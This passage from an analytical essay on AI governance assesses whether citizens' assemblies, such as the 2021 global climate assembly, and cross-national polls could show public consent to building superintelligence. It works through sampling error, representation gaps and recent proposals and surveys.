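It is unknown whether members from authoritarian states spoke freely. Only two of the 13 members interviewed came from East Asia, and the evaluators report no case of a member openly criticizing their own authoritarian government or keeping quiet out of fear. Researchers have ways to estimate how many people hide their opinions, but the evaluators used none of them. In the clearest case of self-censorship, a member from Southeast Asia wanted to object to a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island but held back to avoid hurting the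 feelings of a Chinese member of the group.

Climate was also a fairly safe subject. Nearly every government had signed the Paris Agreement, so members could endorse it without contradicting their governments. If an assembly asked whether anyone, including the Chinese government, should be allowed to build superintelligence, a Chinese member might not have that protection. Even good evidence that members spoke candidly in 2021 would therefore not show that people would do so in an assembly on superintelligence.

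### What 100 people can and cannot settle

Suppose the recruitment had been perfect and the members were a simple random sample of humanity. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a random sample of 100 people and an even split, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way. If 60 members voted to lift a ban on superintelligence, worldwide support could be anywhere from about 50% to about 70%. That result would be barely enough to conclude that support exceeded half, and not enough to tell whether it had reached two-thirds. If only 45% of the world were in favour, a random group of 100 would still produce a majority for lifting the ban about 13% of the time.

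The assembly is even less informative about opinion within individual countries. The margin of error for its 18 Chinese members is 23 points, and Iran's one member cannot represent the range of opinion there. Small minorities may be missing altogether. A view held by 1% of the world's people has more than 80 million supporters, but more than a third of random groups of 100 would include none of them.

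The assembly's real uncertainty differed from the textbook margin of error. Matching the members to the world's population can reduce chance error somewhat, but recruiting through the hosts' acquaintances adds a bias that the formula doesn't account for. A larger assembly recruited in the same way would have less chance error but just as much bias.

Deliberation also changes what the vote measures. After 68 hours of evidence and discussion, the members are no longer typical of the public. In the organisers' surveys, the share of members who were very interested in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53% to 69%. At best, their final vote estimates what everyone would think after the same experience. Most people have not had that experience and have not agreed to anything, so an assembly cannot show that the public buy-in the Statement on Superintelligence requires exists. A poll with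 thousands of respondents would be better evidence of that buy-in.

The members also cannot consent on other people's behalf. Nobody elected them, they represented only themselves under the assembly's own rules, and no law gives these 100 people authority over the rest of humanity. Trial juries are small and unelected too, but a law makes their verdicts binding, and a court can often review them.

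People did not have equal chances of a seat in the 2021 assembly, so it lacked the equality that a supporter of sortition could say gives a fair lottery its authority. Even in a perfect lottery, each person's chance would have been about one in 80 million, which is too small to count as a share in the decision.

An assembly can offer reasoning that other people can check. If its members hear the best arguments on each side, question the experts and explain their conclusion, people who were not there can judge whether the explanation is convincing. The losing side's reasons matter too, because readers can use them to see whether the majority had an answer. The organisers of the 2021 assembly usefully published a note on dissenting and abstaining opinions with the declaration.

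By this standard, the assembly's most distinctive proposal, a law against ecocide, was not among its best. Curato and colleagues found that members had not looked closely at how the law would work or whether it would be effective. Members justified it with principles, such as fairness, that hardly anyone would dispute. An assembly on superintelligence could make the same mistake by calling for AI that is safe and benefits everyone. To help decision-makers, it would have to say how much risk is acceptable, who would lose out from delay, and what evidence would change its members' minds.

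Several separate assemblies would also be more informative than one. If five groups with different experts and hosts reached the same conclusion for similar reasons, critics could not easily attribute it to one booklet or one set of acquaintances. If the groups disagreed, the public would learn that a single assembly's result had depended on who took part.

### Influence on COP26 and plans for a larger assembly

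António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the assembly, and Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, spoke at the launch of its declaration in Glasgow. The organisers obtained speaking slots at five events in the conference area restricted to accredited participants and at two in the public area. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. Media coverage was also thin, and they found only 56 online articles in English.

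No negotiator had promised to respond to the declaration, and the members finished the interim text too late for the organisers to campaign on it before the conference. The organisers had more experience of running citizens' assemblies than of climate diplomacy, and some had expected institutions to ignore the result. The question was also so broad that it produced general principles, while the negotiators were working through specific agenda items.

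Watching COP26 sobered the members, and a large majority did not feel that world leaders had addressed the issues that mattered to them. By the end, 94% still told the organisers that the assembly could make at least some difference. Its effects were clearer at home, where some members became activists in their communities and one took a job with an environmental organisation.

Curato and colleagues suggest that a future assembly could concentrate on one item that governments are about to negotiate. A narrow question is easier to act on, but it gives more power to whoever chooses it. An organiser of the 2021 assembly remarked that the more citizens set their own agenda, the further they may end up from any particular policy debate. For superintelligence, a body with the power to lift a ban could agree beforehand to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendation and to let members reject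 the options it gave them.

The organisers saw 2021 as a trial run. They hoped to repeat the location lottery with 1,000 points, which would reduce the textbook margin of error from about ten points to three. In the longer term, they wanted a permanent global assembly by 2030, with more than 10 million people taking part each year. That would be about one person in 800, and a place in a local discussion would not be the same as a vote in the central assembly. When evaluators interviewed regional coordinators more than a year after the last session, the coordinators were still waiting for the central group to decide what to do next. They could not tell the hosts and members who kept asking when the next assembly would be.

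## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on advanced AI

Proposals for a global assembly on AI go back to at least 2023. They became more pressing in 2026, when the heads of leading companies began to say that the technology might be advancing too fast. The proposals differ over who should convene the assembly and how it should meet. The most important question for public consent is what would happen if the members said no. An assembly can refuse permission for superintelligence only if whoever is building it must then stop. Otherwise, it can only state principles that companies and governments are free to ignore.

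### An assembly to set the pace

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the leading laboratories and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister.

Landemore and Tang's essay appeared eleven days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators continuing access to his company's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that agreement among executives will stop the race, because Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. They believe everyone would gain from a shared slowdown if each side could trust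 the others to keep to it.

In their view, that trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators could provide some of the verification by reporting whether a laboratory was keeping to its pace. But the laboratories engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly of ordinary people from around the world, with no stake in any company, might be more credible.

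An assembly that witnesses a slowdown checks whether others are keeping a promise. It does not decide whether they may build superintelligence, as a public giving or refusing consent would. Setting the pace comes closer to consent, since the assembly could choose a pace of zero. However, Landemore and Tang rely on mutual assurance rather than coercion, so a refusal would hold only as long as each power preferred a shared halt to a race and believed that the other would respect it.

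The assembly would also have to be credible to both the American and Chinese governments. American officials might doubt that its Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might distrust a process that Western academics had designed. Choosing members by lottery would help, because neither government could pick them. But the organisers of the 2021 climate assembly relied on local organisations to find candidates, and a government could pressure such organisations.

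In an essay published a month earlier, Landemore wrote that citizens' assemblies need official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. An assembly that governments do not control will be more credible, but it will have power only if governments, including those of the United States and China, agree to respect its decision before they know what it is.

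Tang has seen such an arrangement work on a smaller scale. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements made with generative AI. According to Tang, it then chose 447 people to mirror the population and seated them at tables of ten. The AI only facilitated the discussions, and a participant had to persuade the other nine people at the table before an idea could go further.

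Tang says that Taiwan now holds assemblies for every category of AI risk, and that the people harmed by each kind of system help to draw up "the social licence for those systems to enter Taiwan". A government can enforce such a licence by keeping a product out of its market, but it could not protect its people from a superintelligence abroad in the same way.

### A global constitution in three tiers

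Landemore set out a more detailed plan in August 2026. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold deliberations in person in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. She had called for something similar with Andrew Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Since there may not be time, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes to start with a faster process and correct it later:

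1. Chatbots would ask people around the world what they want from AI, and AI models would turn the answers into a short interim draft within months. Organisers could also break the results down by region, so that disagreements stayed visible.
2. People would discuss the issues with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They would check the models' draft and could replace parts of it.
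3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore sees the United Nations as its natural convener.

The first tier would depend on the reach of a few companies. According to Landemore, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta AI reported about as many, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. Even with no overlap between their users, that would be about 2.9 billion people, or 35% of humanity. If 60% of these users wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence but only 40% of everybody else did, the consultation would show a clear majority in favour when the true figure for the world was 47%, and asking more users would not correct the error.

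Landemore accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without declaring those constitutions void. This is a good defence of a draft that people can revise, but it only weakly supports permission to build superintelligence, because the people left out might never get a chance to revise that decision.

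She suggests asking people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Someone could answer the second question by saying that nobody should build superintelligence. But many people would probably talk about things closer to their lives, such as their jobs or children, and their silence about superintelligence would not amount to permission. The third-tier referendums would be better suited to asking about superintelligence directly, and they could have legal force in countries whose constitutions allow it.

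Landemore says the finished constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would invoke it, and states that ignored it would damage their reputations. She expects its influence to grow over decades, but admits that many countries violate the Declaration every day.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a poor model for superintelligence. Governments adopted it in 1948, but the two main treaties that turned its principles into binding law came into force only in 1976. AI companies hope to build superintelligence in much less time. And when a government jails a critic, others can condemn it and press for the prisoner's release, and the norm survives, whereas a norm against building superintelligence might fail completely the first time anyone broke it.

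Landemore also expects those who refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable supplies of chips and computing power. Losing chips could hurt far more than criticism, but governments and companies would have to impose that penalty because the assembly would not control the supply. The penalty would also fall most heavily on countries that depend on others for their computing power. The countries most able to build superintelligence would have less to fear, and some of them would be deciding whether to impose the penalty on themselves.

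The plan is incomplete as a way of giving or refusing consent. Its global assembly could declare that humanity does not permit superintelligence, but the declaration would be only a principle until governments made it law.

### Five options and a campaign at the UN

Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, had already compared several designs in 2024. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options, drawn up after interviews and workshops in mid-2024. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) briefly explains how several of them would work. The last column of the table covers what would follow if participants rejected superintelligence.

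| Option | How it would work | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens discuss the work of AI summits and scientific reports | A comment on decisions that others make |
| Independent global assembly | An assembly on AI publishes consensus reports and tries to shift public debate | A public appeal that nobody has to answer |
| Distributed dialogues | Partners hold local discussions on a common plan, and a global report combines the findings | Pressure on local and national politicians |
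| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather views on a large scale for companies and policymakers | Advice that companies and policymakers may ignore |
| Commissioning body | An expert group pays existing assemblies to discuss AI | Whatever force the existing assembly's decisions have |

All five would produce advice, and the independent assembly might have the weakest connection to anyone in authority, although it sounds the most powerful. The commissioning body is more promising because it could put a question about superintelligence to assemblies that already have an official place in their countries' politics. Davies gives the more modest example of a standing climate assembly that considers AI's effects on the environment.

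In 2026 Connected by Data and its partners began a campaign for a "citizens' track", a permanent link between public deliberation and international talks on AI. More than 50 people joined the first meeting in March (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026). The model came partly from climate politics. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) had described a new standing global assembly that would deal first with climate and COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. A citizens' track on climate was launched there, and Connected by Data promised in *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) to apply its lessons to AI.

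The campaign's immediate target was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other organisations in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The campaign made moderate requests. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for the UN's scientific panel on AI to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. It also proposed that the Dialogue choose questions that needed wider public deliberation and invite people around the world to form assemblies on them.

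The campaign held a session at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026). Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the campaign's sessions as part of a wider day of events for civil society and others. At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI website published recommendations for how the next Dialogue could support such a track, which suggests that the first had not established one. By September the campaign was running workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington on a toolkit for community assemblies.

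Even a formal role in the Dialogue would have let citizens join a discussion without letting them decide whether to permit superintelligence. The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. The co-chairs also stressed the need to help countries develop their own AI. A citizens' assembly that wanted to refuse superintelligence would have been raising a subject outside these themes.

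Shortly before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warned in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the Dialogue could become a symbolic event. They wanted a short list of tasks, named people in charge of them, regular reporting and a formal route for outside evidence. These would also help a citizens' track, because governments would at least find it harder to ignore an assembly they had to answer in public.

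The campaign's white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), leaves room for many kinds of assembly. It urges practitioners to produce good evidence for the public and support community assemblies, and calls for links between local and transnational discussions. The executive summary, which the Social Science Research Council reprinted, says that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless the people affected can shape it. That is a strong argument for public participation, but people can take part in many decisions about AI without ever being asked whether superintelligence should exist.

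### Giving an assembly something to withhold

An assembly with real power would need control over something that developers want. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested that a global citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's appointed board. With a board's full powers, the assembly could forbid OpenAI to train a superintelligent system, but it could not stop competitors from training one. If its members only joined the existing board, they might be outvoted.

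Governments could instead use their spending to influence AI companies. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier proposes an American council that includes 100 people from across the country. They would serve for two years, after three months of briefings on AI. The council would choose three constitutions (sets of principles for AI models to follow) from a pool that includes drafts by the laboratories. Frazier links these to federal contracts, so companies would have a financial reason to care about the choice. But this choice assumes that companies will build the models, and a member who opposes superintelligence would need an option to reject all the constitutions.

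Citizens' assemblies rarely make the final decision, even where they are a permanent part of government. In Brussels, groups of 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament develop proposals together, and Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) reports that elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the proposals. Most of the supporters interviewed for the article are content with this because they want to strengthen representative democracy rather than replace it.

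A global assembly could use a version of the same arrangement. Governments could first ban superintelligence by treaty and agree not to lift the ban without the assembly's approval. They could still keep the ban even if the assembly approved lifting it. This is easier for governments to accept than handing over the whole decision, and it fits the Statement on Superintelligence. But the assembly could play this role only once the treaty was in place.

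A global citizens' assembly would need supporters after it disbanded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on temporary groups chosen by lottery and asks researchers to study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Parties, unions and campaign groups can punish a government that ignores an assembly, but a hundred former members scattered across the world would have little chance of doing so.

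### Local assemblies and a global decision

Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on technology governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the institute DemocracyNext, prefer local deliberation. A practical argument for it is that people can judge an AI system in their own school or hospital from experience, speak their own language, and take their conclusions to officials who can act on them. DemocracyNext cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning. Far fewer assemblies have been global, and the global climate assembly of 2021 had little visible effect on policy.

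Local deliberation could also avoid some of that assembly's faults, such as its dependence on interpreters. Separate assemblies in each country could include many more people and examine how people in different places see the same question.

The localist objection is strong for most uses of AI but weak for superintelligence. Local people can decide whether their hospital uses an AI system, and the result mostly affects them. But a town cannot refuse superintelligence on behalf of another town, and its own refusal will not protect it if a laboratory elsewhere builds a system that escapes human control.

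The two levels can work together. In a conversation about Taiwan's methods, Tang proposed linking online agenda-setting to regional assemblies, and linking those assemblies to a global one. Landemore's third tier has a similar structure. For superintelligence, local assemblies could hear the evidence and give their reasons, but combining their answers would still require a rule. Counting each assembly equally would have the same drawback as counting each state equally.

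### Companies and their models as intermediaries

Landemore's fastest tier would let companies run the consultation even though they stand to profit if people say yes. They could influence the wording, the background information and who is invited. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) asks for governance that is at least representative, transparent and accountable. A company that consulted its own customers through its own chatbot would struggle to meet any of these standards.

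The companies' record suggests that they find it easier to consult the public than to give up control. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and train a model on them. The model's answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. But Landemore notes that when Anthropic produced a new constitution in January 2026, a small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outsiders and the model itself, even though the company had by then interviewed nearly 81,000 users. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow.

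Meta went further by holding a real discussion on a large scale. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in its online deliberations on bullying in virtual reality. But a company can consult generously about the rules for its product and still resist a vote on whether to build the product at all. In essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract participation without giving people influence, and Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens' voices with AI versions of them.

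Landemore responds that the UN should guarantee that companies do not end up owning the process, and that later tiers should return the debate to people. These safeguards would take effect after the companies had collected the first answers and their models had written the first draft. It would be safer for an outside body to write the questions from the start, hold the original answers and publish the count, leaving the companies to provide little more than a way to reach people.

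The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI summaries of opinions as a way to include far more people than the tens or hundreds in a usual assembly, but the models' apparent values could skew those summaries. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models appeared more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed. The models also tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world.

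Suppose 70% of people would accept superintelligence under certain conditions and 30% would never accept it. A model used to find common ground could write that people want AI to be safe and fairly shared. Nearly everyone might agree with that sentence, but it would hide the most important disagreement. Landemore suggests publishing results by region and having several models debate, so that readers can see which positions the models considered and dropped. She recognises that models with similar biases could still miss the same views, so human deliberation has to correct them.

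This objection is much weaker for a direct question about permission. If people answer "yes", "no" or "only if certain conditions are met", organisers can count the answers. Models may help to sort the reasons people give, but organisers do not need them to determine what the public thinks. Before using a model, organisers could test it on answers they had already counted, and reject it if its summary left out small groups.

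### Slow assemblies and technical questions

A global assembly takes time. The 2021 climate assembly met for 11 weeks, after months of preparation, and Landemore expects the full third tier of her plan to take several years. AI companies can release several new models in that time. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne replies that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene quickly. Quick reconvening is plausible for a standing panel whose members already know the subject, though they would become less typical of the public as they learned more.

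The forum post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that assemblies decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, because assemblies are too slow to manage one themselves. They could also review afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately. For superintelligence, setting limits beforehand is much more valuable, because a review might come too late.

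A slow assembly is better suited to deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence than whether to impose one. While a ban is in force, delay keeps the risk from growing, although it also postpones any benefits. If there is no ban, companies can keep trying to build superintelligence while the assembly deliberates.

Some questions also need expertise that ordinary people do not have. For example, an assembly could not tell from a few weeks of briefings whether a safety test had missed a dangerous ability in a new model. Xiyue's post describes values and acceptable risk as more suitable subjects. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly has one condition for scientists and one for the public.

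In practice, deciding how much risk is acceptable overlaps with judging how large the risk is. Suppose an assembly decided that a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction was acceptable but a one-in-a-thousand chance was not. If experts disagreed about which estimate was right, the choice of experts would determine whether the assembly gave permission. The assembly could ask for evidence from researchers with opposing views and say in advance how it would treat disagreement. It might, for example, refuse permission unless even the more worried experts put the risk below its limit. Setting such a rule would let members decide who should bear the danger of a wrong estimate without having to calculate the risk themselves.

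## Polling the same question across countries

Unlike an assembly of a hundred people, coordinated polls might show what billions of people think, if pollsters combined the answers from each country into a figure for the world. The United Nations has done this for climate change, but no pollster is known to have done it for superintelligence.

### The Peoples' Climate Vote

The nearest model is the Peoples' Climate Vote, a telephone survey that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran with the University of Oxford. *Peoples Climate Vote Report 2024* (Flynn, Tovar Jardon et al., 2024) reports 73,765 interviews in 77 countries, which hold 87% of the world's population. One of the 15 questions was "Should your country strengthen or weaken its commitments to address climate change?" Worldwide, 80% said strengthen. When asked whether countries should work together on climate change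 even if they disagree about trade or security, 86% said yes.

In most countries the polling firm GeoPoll dialled random mobile numbers, so almost anyone aged 15 or over with a mobile phone could have been called. But it used landlines in Italy, and in some countries it called people picked at random for an earlier survey. In Colombia, these people gave 70% of the interviews. To find enough teenagers and people with little schooling, interviewers sometimes asked whoever answered to hand the phone to someone else in the household.

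Random selection matters more than the number of people polled. According to UNDP's *Learn more about the vote*, the first edition of the vote in 2021 collected answers from 1.2 million people through adverts in mobile games. That is 16 times as many as in 2024, but all of them played such games and chose to respond.

GeoPoll's interviewers worked in 87 languages, and more than 9,000 respondents had never attended school. The Oxford team weighted the answers in two steps. First, it compared each country's sample with its population across up to 32 groups defined by age, gender and schooling. If a group made up 4% of the population but only 2% of the sample, for example, each of its answers would count about double. Most of these corrections were small. The team then combined the countries in proportion to their populations, which made a much larger difference. Each of the 921 people interviewed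 in China stood for about 1.5 million others, and each of the 995 in Samoa for a little over 200.

China and India dominate the world figure. On an evenly divided question, the figure's standard margin of error would be about one percentage point, mostly from those two countries. Interviewing more people there would be the cheapest way for organisers of a poll on superintelligence to improve the world figure. They would also have to watch for bias, because a ten-point error in the Chinese result would move the world figure by about two points.

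The survey covered many authoritarian states, and people there were not consistently less willing to take part than people in democracies.

| Country | Interviews | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| China | 921 | 4.9% |
| Russia | 923 | 1.2% |
| Iran | 969 | 12.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 905 | 7.9% |
| Nicaragua | 1,074 | 24.3% |
| United States | 902 | 2.9% |
| Germany | 911 | 3.2% |
| Australia | 1,001 | 1.2% |

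The poll did not cover North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus or Syria, among other countries. In the authoritarian states that GeoPoll did reach, not everyone praised their government. In Iran, 55% said that their country was addressing climate change badly, while 81% of Saudis said that theirs was doing well. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many people were afraid to say what they thought.

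The interviews took place over about nine months. GeoPoll had finished in Algeria by early September 2023 and did not start in Australia until February 2024. Opinions on climate change probably changed little in that time, but opinions on AI could shift sharply after a serious accident or the release of a striking new system. A poll on superintelligence would therefore need to run everywhere within a few weeks.

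### What pollsters have asked about AI

No known worldwide poll has asked whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence, or what would have to happen first. As of August 2025, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, Ready Research's catalogue of survey questions, listed five questions on banning superintelligence, all from one organisation in one country. It listed another six, from two countries, on pausing AI development for six months. The Future of Life Institute released a further poll with its Statement that October, but it surveyed only Americans.

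The closest cross-national poll is one that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed over 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the poll, between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country chose the pause, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

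Digi24 also writes that a majority of adults want a pause. The figures do not quite support this, since even the British result is within the 2.2-point margin of error of an even split. A pause in AI development is also different from a ban on superintelligence. As reported, the two options leave out how long the pause would last, who would enforce it and what would end it. The six countries are all Western democracies and have about 8% of the world's population.

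Pollsters have asked people in China about AI, but not about consent to superintelligence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examines general attitudes to AI and support for its military use, using an online Ipsos survey from January 2026 of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and Taiwan. If Ipsos could ask people in China about military AI, pollsters may also be able to ask them about superintelligence, but the authorities might object to a question that invited people to refuse something their government wanted.

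Polls that cover more of the world ask broader questions, and the impression they give depends heavily on which question it was:

- Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as reported by Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.
- Pew Research Center found more caution than excitement in a 2025 survey of 25 countries, according to a secondary account, New Space Economy's *New Poll*.
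- Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026).
- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Pew, Ipsos and a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG among others, reports that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that nervousness is growing.

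These findings are compatible, because someone can like the AI they use today and worry about future AI. But none of them shows whether people would permit superintelligence.

Attitudes to AI also differ by region, so Politico's results may not hold in other countries. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Support for a pause might therefore be much lower in Indonesia than in Britain, but confirming this would require a poll in Indonesia.

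### Interviews with 81,000 users

For the largest recent consultation on AI, held over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, rather than the general public, to be interviewed by a version of its model Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

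A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But these people chose to use an AI product and then chose to be interviewed about it. Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns. People who avoid AI, cannot afford it or have no internet access could not take part.

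The interviewees were also spread unevenly across the world. About 23,000, or 29%, came from North America, which has about 5% of the world's people. About 2,000, or 2.5%, came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15%. Anthropic could correct these proportions by giving more weight to the African answers, but the result would still describe Claude users who volunteered for an interview with a chatbot, and they cannot stand in for other people in the same places.

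The day after publication, Anthropic changed its claim that 67% of people globally viewed AI positively to 67% of "interviewees". Such interviews cannot measure how many people hold each view, but they are useful for finding out why people hold it, and they could help organisers discover which answers a poll on superintelligence should offer.

The Collective Intelligence Project comes closer to a world sample with its Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and says that the group questions "a representative sample of the globe" every other month through an online tool that uses AI. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, in which the group asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share the wealth that AI creates.

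If those 1,041 people were a true random sample of humanity, the world figure would have a margin of error of three points. But the sample averages only 16 people per country, which gives a margin of almost 25 points, so it could not show whether most individual countries agreed. It would also leave out anyone who could not get online. The dialogues are more valuable for their frequency, because opinion on superintelligence may change with each new generation of models, and a group that already polls every two months could repeat a question about permission before each major step.

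### How discussion moved opinions

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. It is similar to a citizens' assembly but costs less, and it can involve more people because participants only fill in a questionnaire at the end instead of agreeing on a text. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run several of these polls across countries.

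At the October 2024 forum, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the method and results. Each country held its own discussions. Participants read background material on the benefits and drawbacks of each proposal, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A control group of about 1,000 other people answered the same two surveys without joining the discussions. If opinions changed among the participants but not in the control group, the discussions were probably the reason.

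In several countries, participants became much more positive about AI's benefits. They became more likely to agree that AI agents save companies time and help people be creative, and less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. But they also became more doubtful that AI would reduce loneliness. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still struggled with technical ones, such as why models produce false statements.

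In the American poll of 2025, by contrast, people who knew more about AI's abilities were more often opposed to superhuman AI. More knowledge does not move opinion in a fixed direction, and the topic probably explains much of the difference. Meta's forum covered questions such as whether an agent should remember a user's preferences. Participants wanted to be asked before it did so and to know what it was doing. The forum's two themes did not include whether companies should build far more powerful systems, so its results do not show what people would say about that after a similar discussion.

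Accounts of the forums' size differ. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) gives a total of 1,500 people in six countries for the two forums on AI. But it lists Brazil and Germany among the six, and the 2024 forum had five other countries, which would make at least seven. Landemore says each forum had more than 1,000 participants. The 2024 forum had about 180 people per country, so the margin of error for a national result would be about seven percentage points even if the samples were perfectly random.

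Siu, who helps to run the Stanford lab, also announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, but thinks that voluntary experiments are not enough. The method would suit superintelligence well if somebody other than a developer chose the question. Organisers could run it alongside an ordinary poll in the same countries, though the results might conflict. Suppose 60% of the public would permit superintelligence under certain conditions, but only 40% of those who had discussed it would. The first figure would show what the public currently thinks, but the second would reflect a better-informed judgement, and consent requires information. It would be hard to claim strong public buy-in while the two differed, because support that falls when people learn more is a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

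### When part of the world is missing

Suppose pollsters cannot work in countries that hold a quarter of humanity, and 64% of people in the rest of the world say yes to a proposal. World support could then be anywhere from 48% (0.75 × 64%), if everyone in the unpolled countries would have said no, to 73% (48% + 25%), if everyone there would have said yes. The poll therefore cannot establish whether most of the world agrees.

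More generally, if a share *m* of humanity is missing from the poll and a share *p* of the rest says yes, world support lies between (1 − *m*)*p* and (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*. The range is as wide as the missing share, so interviewing more people in the countries already polled would not narrow it.

| Who is missing | Share of humanity | World support if 64% of the rest say yes | Support needed among the rest to be sure of a world majority |
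|---|---|---|---|
| The countries outside the climate vote | 13% | 56–69% | 58% |
| China alone | 17% | 53–70% | Just over 60% |
| A quarter of humanity | 25% | 48–73% | 67% |
| All autocracies | 74% | 17–91% | Impossible |

A result of 64% proves a world majority only if the poll leaves out less than about 22% of humanity. Proving two-thirds support is much harder. If the poll leaves out a quarter of humanity, 89% of everyone else would have to agree.

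In the climate vote, 80% favoured stronger commitments, but the poll did not cover 13% of humanity. If the national figures were accurate, world support was between 70% and 83%, which is a majority even if everyone left out disagreed. People are unlikely to agree as widely about superintelligence, judging by the even split over a pause in the six Western countries.

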